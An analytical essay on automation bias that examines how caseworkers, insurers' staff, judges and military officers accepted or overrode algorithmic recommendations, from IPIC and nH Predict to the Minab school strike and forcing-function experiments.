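Britain's Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend which immigration cases staff should act on next. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, draws on documents the group spent a year obtaining. It reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and that they have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that officials with heavy caseloads will find it much easier to accept recommendations than to reject them.

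The Home Office defended IPIC to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection and freedom-of-information regulator. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) records that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and that the department encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. Accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger the action, which someone still has to enter in another system. The Home Office maintains that IPIC recommends which case to look at, never whether to grant or refuse an application or bail, but Privacy International points to training materials that mention bail conditions and deportations.

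The regulator accepted the Home Office's account in a dispute over which documents the department could withhold, and did not investigate how caseworkers use the tool. Privacy International filed a separate 94-page complaint in August 2025. Computer Weekly reports that the group accuses the Home Office of using "design nudges" to get caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. Neither side has published how often staff reject the tool's recommendations or how often the recommendations are wrong.

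How much would a written explanation matter? Suppose an official has read the file and believes there is a probability *q* that the recommendation is wrong. Either mistake, accepting a bad recommendation or rejecting a good one, would cost the official 10 units of trouble, and writing the explanation costs *r*. Rejecting is then worthwhile only if

$$q > 0.5 + \frac{r}{20}$$

If explaining a rejection takes no effort, the official rejects the recommendation whenever it is more likely wrong than right. If the explanation takes 4 units of effort, the official has to be 70% sure the recommendation is wrong, and if it takes 10, even certainty is not enough. But if each mistake harmed the official by 100 units, an explanation taking 4 units would raise the threshold only to 52%. The extra effort of rejecting therefore has the most influence over people who have little to lose from a mistake. In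 immigration cases, the migrant usually suffers most from a wrong decision.

Written reasons let managers see why staff reject a recommendation and correct the system. The Home Office could keep that benefit and reduce the bias towards accepting recommendations by asking for an equally short reason for each acceptance, although staff might soon paste in the same sentence every time.

### naviHealth and the one per cent target

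Older Americans can get their public health insurance through private companies under Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth Group is the largest of these insurers. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care for patients who move from hospital to a nursing home, including decisions on how long the insurer will keep paying. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints a 2023 investigation of naviHealth by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT, who drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

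naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of 6 million earlier patients, and forecasts how long the patient will need to stay. Several former employees told STAT that they found the forecasts helpful. Their complaint was about what happened after UnitedHealth's Optum division bought the company in 2020. Managers began to question attempts to extend care beyond the forecast date, and asked whether employees who made them repeatedly needed retraining.

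In 2022 the company set its case managers a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the forecast days. In 2023 it reduced the margin to less than 1%. The target applied to the total for all of a case manager's patients, so one patient could stay much longer than forecast if others left early.

That margin is tight. Suppose a case manager handles 300 patients a year with an average forecast of 17 days. The forecasts are right on average, but the stay each patient needs typically differs from the forecast by six days in either direction. If the case manager follows medical need, chance alone will push the total more than 3% over the forecast in about 7% of years, and more than 1% over in about 31%. Under the 1% target, an employee whose every decision was correct would fail nearly one year in three, and could dependably pass only by ending some stays early.

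Amber Lynch, a former case manager, told STAT that the company fired her for missing her goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. She blamed her workload for the delays. Another case manager, who had 27 patients and in one recent week 40, thought it was impossible to process all their information correctly.

The company's physician reviewers, not the case managers, made the final decision to stop payment. In 2021, employees complained that a reviewer was cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, against the employees' clear recommendations. A supervisor answered that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company told STAT that it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains reviewers to read every document in a case.

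If the employees' account is right, the case managers had judged the cases themselves and then had to give way. The reviewer, whose decision counted, may have been the one deferring. A survey asking case managers whether they trusted nH Predict would not have revealed the problem.

UnitedHealth rejects the charge that it uses the tool, or rewards employees for using it, to deny care. It says that medical directors make all adverse decisions under Medicare's rules. A spokesperson did not dispute the 1% target but described it as one of several measures based on company-wide data. The spokesperson said managers do not apply it to individual patients or judge employees by it alone. The dispute is therefore about how the target affected decisions. A target for the total can influence individual cases even if managers never mention them, because those cases make up the total.

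UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that the company's roughly 2,000 care coordinators may approve care but not deny it, and must refer any doubtful case to one of about 122 medical directors. Under these rules, refusing care takes more work than granting it, the reverse of IPIC. But the target discouraged approvals, because an employee who has to account for extra days at the next performance review may not feel free to approve them, even if approval takes only a click.

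Patients' families sued in 2023. A federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of their claims but kept those based on the insurance contract, in which UnitedHealth had stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The case therefore depends partly on whether the people who formally made the decisions also made them in practice, which a doctor's signature may not settle.

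*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce performance evaluations and pay records for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations, but not the algorithm's source code. The magistrate judge postponed deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

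The order cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the former employees' account, but UnitedHealth adopted the algorithm at the same time as naviHealth's wider management of care, so stricter human reviewers could also have increased denials. Comparing denials just before and just after patients' forecast dates would be more informative, because a sudden jump on that day would be hard to explain by medical need.

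The lawsuit was still in its early stages in the summer of 2026. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action. In August, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence about insurance premiums, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

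### Cigna's batches

Cigna, another large US insurer, has a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which flags claims that don't match a list of tests and treatments Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. The news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials in ten seconds.

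The 300,000 denials took doctors about 100 hours, at 1.2 seconds each. At five minutes each, the time the benefits clerk needs for a set of payslips, they would have taken 25,000 hours. One doctor signed 121,000 of them in two months, which would have taken more than 10,000 hours at that pace. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PXDX cases they had cleared.

The company had a financial reason for leaving the files unread. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 claims a year it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual review by a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars per denial. Even at $200 each, those reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the refusals would have saved.

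This is therefore hardly a case of *gradual* deference. Cigna's doctors need not have lost the habit of reading files, because the company had designed a process in which they didn't read them. Nor had anyone examined these claims before, since Cigna had paid for every nerve test "without review", according to its own presentation. The new process shifted the cost of a mistake on an unread claim from the insurer to the patient.

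Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal these refusals. If 10% of the 17,800 refusals were wrong, there would be 1,780 errors and only 890 appeals, so at least half of the errors would go unchallenged, even if every appeal was justified. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. Cigna's first reviewer upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

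Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and that patients do not lose care because it reviews claims only after treatment. It called the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them "incorrect" but declined to give details. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews the PXDX claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to refuse payments that Cigna was entitled to refuse. Cigna may have been entitled to refuse most of them, but someone would have to review a sample of the files to find out how many.

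Patients also sued Cigna. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse it of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed in March 2025. The judge found that none of the six named patients had made an adequate claim for the denied benefits, but allowed them to try again. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), by August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides had agreed to share witness interviews with a second PXDX lawsuit in Connecticut.

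### People who did not defer

The influence of a risk score on Kentucky judges faded with time, the opposite of gradual deference. In 2011 the state required judges to consult the score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, and made release the default for those at low or moderate risk. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and that judges drifted back towards their old habits over the following years.

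Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac also studied Virginia, where judges see a risk score when sentencing people for certain nonviolent crimes. The scores influenced sentences, but judges often departed from them, and neither imprisonment nor reoffending clearly fell overall. Judges were particularly lenient with young defendants, whose age raises their scores. These judges may have misjudged the danger, or they may believe that young people deserve less punishment for the same crime, a consideration the score was not designed to measure.

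In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared what staff did with the scores they had seen and the scores they should have seen. Staff followed the recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their disagreement was therefore related to real errors, which an override rate alone could not show.

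Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts from prescribing software. Some may have closed the alerts unread, like the clerk with the fraud warnings. The override rate does not show whether clinicians heeded the alerts that mattered. If 5 of every 100 alerts matter and a doctor heeds 10, those 10 might include all 5 or none.

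### What separates the groups

| Case | What it took to depart from the system | Pressure from above | Information besides the recommendation | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's doctors | Opening a claim instead of signing a batch | Monthly scorecard | Patient files, reportedly unopened | Signed denials in bulk |
| naviHealth's case managers | Justifying extra days to managers | Forecast used as a target | Records and contact with patients | Often disagreed, then gave way |
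| IPIC caseworkers | A written explanation | No accept or reject targets, according to the Home Office | Immigration records | – |
| VioGén officers | Raising the score by hand | – | The woman's own account | Kept about 95% of scores |
| Allegheny call staff | A supervisor's approval in some cases | Supervisor | The call and the family's records | Followed wrong scores less often |
| Kentucky and Virginia judges | A judicial decision | No line manager | Evidence and argument in court | Often departed from scores |
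| Doctors with drug alerts | Usually dismissing a message | – | Knowledge of the patient | Dismissed half or more |

No other column in the table explains the last one by itself. Effort clearly matters at the extremes, since a drug alert takes a moment to dismiss and a Cigna claim would have taken minutes to examine. But Allegheny's staff resisted wrong scores even though they needed permission to override them, while VioGén's officers kept nearly every score when they could have raised it themselves.

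How supervisors respond to a disagreement seems to matter more than whether they hear about it. A supervisor in Allegheny considered whether a particular family's case justified an exception. According to former employees, a naviHealth manager had a percentage target, which each exception made harder to meet. Both arrangements required staff to explain themselves, but the target gave the naviHealth manager a reason to prefer agreement whatever the explanation. Judges have no manager of either kind, which helps explain why a law requiring them to consult a score changed so little in Kentucky. The lack of a manager also makes it hard to correct a judge who ignores a good score out of habit.

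No doctor, however independent or well trained, can use a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. More time would probably help naviHealth's case managers less than it would help the physicians who overruled them, because the case managers said they mainly lacked power.

Independent information is the hardest of these conditions to do without. Allegheny's staff could compare a score with what the caller had just told them, and judges hear both sides before they decide. A VioGén officer also hears the woman's account, but turns it into answers on a questionnaire, so much of what the officer knows is already in the score. The officer may feel there is nothing to add, even though her tone of voice or an unrecorded threat could justify a higher rating.

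These cases differ in too many ways to show how much each condition contributes. Judges differ from insurance staff in training, status and job security as well as in how long they spend on a case. The software fault in Allegheny is more useful because only the accuracy of the score varied, while the staff, their supervisors and the rules stayed the same. Software faults are common, but most institutions just correct them. If they kept both the faulty and the corrected recommendations, they could count how many of the wrong ones their staff had followed without having to introduce errors deliberately.

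## Investigations of military incidents

Armed forces investigate some of their worst mistakes in detail. A good investigation can establish what an override rate can't, such as who looked at which screen, what it displayed and how many seconds they had. But investigators start from a disaster, which makes officers look more deferential than they are. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrongly, and officers reject 15 of those 20. Investigators who study the five wrong strikes will find that an officer approved the recommendation every time, although officers accepted only a quarter of the wrong recommendations.

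The 15 rejections usually leave nothing to investigate. A famous exception is the 1983 decision by Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who judged a computer's warning of an American missile launch to be false and did not alert his superiors. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people who want a "human in the loop" have someone like Petrov in mind. Officers are typically less independent than Petrov and less deferential than the disasters suggest.

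Armies also classify many of the files on these incidents, and the organisation that made the mistake often decides what to publish. Much of what the public knows about recent cases comes from anonymous officials, who may want to blame another office, the software or a policy they opposed.

### The Patriot batteries and the USS Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men aboard. British and American inquiries published their main findings, so the basic facts are well established.

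The first battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They believed the missile was heading towards them and fired. In the second incident, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

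In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. This approach suits an attack by many missiles at once, when people can't react fast enough. But in the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken an aircraft for a missile once every 10,000 sorties, a hypothetical rate, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly one alarm in three would have been for a friendly aircraft.

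The army had taught these crews to defer to the system, so their deference had not developed gradually. A crew that stopped to check a real anti-radiation missile might have died. The Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, the displays and the training.

The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when the US cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people. The ship's combat system had correctly tracked the airliner climbing and received a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them and sending a military code.

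The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The navy's inquiry concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part, because the crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw accordingly. The equipment made such distortion easier because it displayed the aircraft's altitude without showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive readings during a battle.

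O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that later investigations, including one by Newsweek, also blamed overwhelmed personnel. The navy's public account did not mention that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters, which became public only in 1992. A detailed official report can therefore describe what happened at the consoles reliably but still mislead readers about why the ship was there.

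The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 and the crew of the Vincennes in 1988 both accepted the most threatening interpretation available. In 2003 that interpretation came from the computer, and more scepticism towards the software might have saved the Tornado. The Vincennes crew reached that interpretation themselves, and trusting the software might have saved the airliner. Time pressure did not lead both crews to defer to the software, just as it did not always do so in the laboratory.

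### Lavender and the twenty-second approvals

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war, and that officers spent about twenty seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Keating notes that the magazine described these officers as a "rubber stamp" for a system that was wrong in as many as 10% of cases.

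If those figures are right, one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and about 3,700 of those people would have been wrongly marked. The reported check would have spared hardly any of them, because it could catch a woman whom the system had mistaken for a militant but not a man who shared a militant's name. In the checking rule, *d* was close to zero for most errors.

According to the magazine, the army approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct. On this account, the army measured an error rate and decided to accept it. The officers did not describe coming to rely on the lists gradually, so the case resembles Cigna's batches of denials more than a clerk who slowly stops opening payslips.

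The Israeli army rejected the report, denying that it used AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The accounts conflict on what Lavender did but only partly on how people used it, since an army can require independent examination without giving officers time for it. Logs showing how long officers spent on each name and which intelligence they opened would settle much of the dispute, but the army has not published any.

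### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to two US cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, separately identified 157 of the dead and estimated that the toll could be as high as 168.

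The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), found from satellite images rather than confidential accounts that a fence had separated the building from the base between 2013 and 2016. It also found that nearby watchtowers were gone and that the school had gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

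By 26 November the Pentagon still had not released the findings of its investigation into the military's attack on the school. By contrast, after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an intelligence analyst noticed the building was a school and recorded the change in 2019, in a tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

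Senior commanders went ahead despite warnings that the intelligence was severely out of date, according to CNN's sources. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that they did so for "expediency" while rushing to provide targets at the start of the war. The warnings appeared inside the platform where staff develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

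Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same CNN reporting, adds that Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for targets. Analysts responded by first updating the mobile targets that most threatened US forces, such as aircraft. This makes sense under the checking rule if *L* covers only losses to one's own side, because an aircraft may have moved and may attack, while an old building on a naval base seems to pose little danger. But *L* then excludes harm to any civilians who now use the building.

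Bloomberg's account, which draws on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, also cites staff cuts and reliance on AI. The AI system was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and can suggest and rank targets. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that the military's records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended the site for attack on the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the war, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

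Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their role. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped the office's work on updating the list of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals. But he also said the list was already known to be out of date when he worked there, so the cuts may have removed a chance to fix the problem without creating it.

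### How much checking 1,000 targets needs

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. That averages about 340 a day.

Checking all 1,000 targets before the strikes may have been possible. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that people normally review targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If each target needed an hour of an analyst's time, 42 analysts working twelve-hour shifts could finish in two days. US intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with each major military command, though many would have been busy with urgent targets, and some sites would need far more than an hour.

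The number of targets doesn't fully explain the failure, because the United States also chose when the war began and how much to attack on the first day. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) quotes the Israeli military as saying that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. The Patriot crew had a minute because they thought a missile was approaching, but the naval base in Minab had been in the same place for years. Attacking many sites at once can limit the enemy's ability to hit back, which is a reason to attack quickly, but it doesn't justify putting off checks of fixed sites until the last days before the attack.

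More strikes also lead to more mistakes, even if people work just as carefully. At a hypothetical error rate of 0.5 per cent, 1,000 strikes would include five mistakes and 13,000 would include 65. A rise in wrong strikes therefore does not by itself show that officers have started deferring to the AI.

### The dispute over AI's role

Early accounts mostly attributed the strike on the school to human error rather than AI. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which probably reflected a common human failing in war. They said that officers at Central Command had created the strike's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because comparing satellite images or doing a simple internet search would have revealed the school.

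The flaw in that argument is inferring what the system in use did from what an AI system could have found. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven recommended the site anyway. Bloomberg's September account drew on people involved in the internal review, so it may reflect evidence that the officials who spoke in March did not have. But its sources were still anonymous, and some may have had an interest in shifting part of the blame to a computer program.

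The accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Analysts could have failed to update a record, Maven could have recommended the site based on it, and staff could have accepted the recommendation without checking a recent image. In that case, both human error and overreliance on AI would have contributed.

It is unclear whether the United States would have attacked the school without Maven. The country had been planning for a possible war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. If it was, Maven may only have moved the building up the list. The Post also reported that people had added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, but its sources did not know whether the school was among them.

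In 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because of outdated maps. No AI was involved, but military planners deferred to an institution when they assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Central Command's staff may have made a similar assumption about the Defense Intelligence Agency's data, regardless of their opinion of Maven.

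Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions. In October, David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a person had made the final decision about Minab. Both remarks concern who formally made the decision. To find out who effectively made it, investigators would need to know what that person examined before approving the strike.

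Commanders also reportedly overrode correct warnings from the databases, while staff relied on an incorrect recommendation from Maven. Pressure for speed is consistent with both choices, because heeding the warnings would have slowed the work down and accepting the recommendation kept it moving. A general faith in computers could explain only the reliance on Maven.

### What the military did afterwards

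The military was slow to examine its mistake. It normally assesses a notable strike in three stages. Cohen reports that analysts completed the first two within a week, and that these already indicated US responsibility. By early July, nobody had ordered the third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews all the relevant intelligence. A US official said that the Pentagon's separate investigation was meant to replace this stage. CNN's sources said that it didn't have to, and that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what witnesses had told investigators. Commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran might have used that information to avoid repeating the error.

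The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office made dozens of changes to the Maven system. It can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and strengthened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

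Public information could make a real difference because it gives reviewers evidence from outside the military's own records. Reuters, for example, found the school in Iranian business listings. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself, and a flag helps only if someone acts on it, whereas the reported warnings before Minab went unheeded. If the new flags work well, staff may also start to assume that any target without one is safe to strike, which would produce omission errors.

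Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). They were concerned partly because software may propose targets faster than people can verify them. More accurate flags would not solve that problem if the military used the time saved to attack more targets, as the benefits office used its clerks' saved time to raise the quota.

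### The Chinese ship

Two days after the hearing, CNN reported a second case from the same war. In the spring, US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how the report circulated across the US military and caused alarm. An analyst had used AI in preparing it, and it was entirely false. According to Keating, CNN's sources said that military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error. One source believed the incident "almost started a war".

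CNN's account does not explain how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. The system might have invented the cargo, or mistranslated a shipping document that the analyst couldn't read. In either case, the analyst would have been deferring to the system if they could have checked its output and didn't. The system might also have given a cautious answer that the analyst turned into a confident one, in which case the analyst would have been misrepresenting it.

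Keating writes that the incident appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but the published facts can't establish it because they don't show what other evidence the analyst had. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that poor analysts have always failed to question where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

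The people who read the report may have deferred too, possibly without knowing it involved AI. An intelligence report carries the authority of the organisation that issues it, so if this one did not mention the AI, even an officer sceptical of chatbots would have had no special reason to doubt it. Someone eventually caught the error, so at least one check worked. Investigators could learn as much from how that person found the mistake as from how the analyst made it.

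### Maven in Somalia

Individual disasters can't show whether AI makes strikes more or less harmful overall. In November 2026 Airwars tried to address that question by analysing US strikes in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that civilian harm increased after the introduction of Project Maven, from which the current system grew, and finds no evidence that the AI reduced it. The programme reached a base used by US special forces in Somalia in December 2017. Its models searched drone footage and other images for people and vehicles.

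The comparison is useful because military officials often promote AI as a way to make strikes more precise, and a large improvement might have shown up in the record. But it can't show that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used Maven remains secret, so Airwars could not compare AI-assisted strikes with others in the same months. The US government had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have increased civilian harm even without Maven.

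The choice of country also makes it hard to isolate the effect of AI. The official who led Maven's integration described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time. If the military tried out AI where its controls were already weaker, those controls might explain high civilian harm. Comparing harm per strike would at least distinguish more dangerous strikes from a larger number of strikes, but it would not rule out the effect of the new rules.

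Even a proven link between Maven and civilian deaths would not show that operators had deferred to it. Shabibi describes a US attack in Syria in 2019 in which the AI detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in a strike, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home. If his account is correct, the mistake was treating the people in the vehicle as a threat, and the published account does not say whether that judgement came from the software or the commander. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

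Early versions of Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Analysts who deferred to Maven would have made more errors than if they had identified the objects themselves, though the figures do not apply to a fixed building whose coordinates were already in a database.

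### Deference, bad data or a chosen tempo

There is no evidence in any of these cases that software resisted human control, as it would in an overt loss of control. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems used against Iran largely did what people had programmed them to do. It is harder to tell whether officers deferred to the software, judged a target carefully on false information, or had no time for judgement because of the pace their superiors set. The table shows what investigators could look for in a case like Minab.

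| Explanation | What the logs would show | What would probably have prevented the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Officers opened the target's file, and everything in it indicated a military base | Connecting the analyst's 2019 note to the target database |
| Chosen tempo | Every target received little attention, whether a person or Maven had proposed it | Fewer targets on the first day, or more analysts |
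| Deference to AI | Officers had time to look at recent images, but did so less often for targets that Maven recommended | Making officers examine the images before seeing Maven's recommendation |

More than one explanation can be true, because bad data makes deference dangerous and a fast tempo makes the bad data more likely to go unnoticed. The reports on Minab give strong grounds for blaming outdated records, since officials who disagree about AI agree about the records. There is also fairly good evidence that the fast tempo was chosen, because several sources described pressure to produce targets quickly. The claim that staff deferred to Maven depends more heavily on one news organisation's anonymous sources, and nobody has published a comparison like the one in the table's last row.

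A fast tempo can also hide deference from the people who set it. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, notes that under British targeting doctrine a legal adviser assesses whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser assesses whether they should. If each has only seconds, both may rely on the description that came with the recommendation. The file would then contain two approvals that look independent but depend on the same outdated entry.

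To learn how common deference is, a military would need to examine ordinary approvals as well as disasters. It could pick a random sample of past targets, including ones that officers rejected, and have a separate team assess them from fresh images. Comparing those assessments with the original decisions and the viewing logs would show how many wrong recommendations officers caught. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Central Command has the records it would need to check its 13,000 targets this way, and could do so without the time pressure of the original decisions.

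## Trials of ways to keep people judging, and what the law asks

Reviewing old decisions can reveal deference, but it comes too late for the people those decisions harmed. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make people judge a case before they accept a recommendation. Most remedies they have tested change what appears on the screen, which is easier to vary in an experiment than a workload or a manager.

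### Forcing a first judgement or a pause

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts quick acceptance of software's advice, for instance by making people answer before they see it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) reports an influential test in which 199 participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions. In some versions, the advice and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, people had to either answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient.

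| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong advice followed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answers on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, so forcing seems to have made people reject some good advice as well as more of the bad.

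With an AI that was wrong a quarter of the time, the two effects roughly cancelled. If the effects stayed the same size with the benefits software, which is wrong in 5% of files, forcing would lose about five right answers for each one it gained. This is a rough estimate from rounded averages, but it suggests that forcing suits unreliable systems better than reliable ones.

People rated the forcing versions as more complex, and the benefits were uneven. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. The people who gained most also liked the forcing versions less than the ordinary ones. The three forcing versions did not differ detectably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a compulsory wait to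 a button.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *Who Does What?*, a review of language models' roles in decisions, notes that forcing made automation bias worse in some studies.

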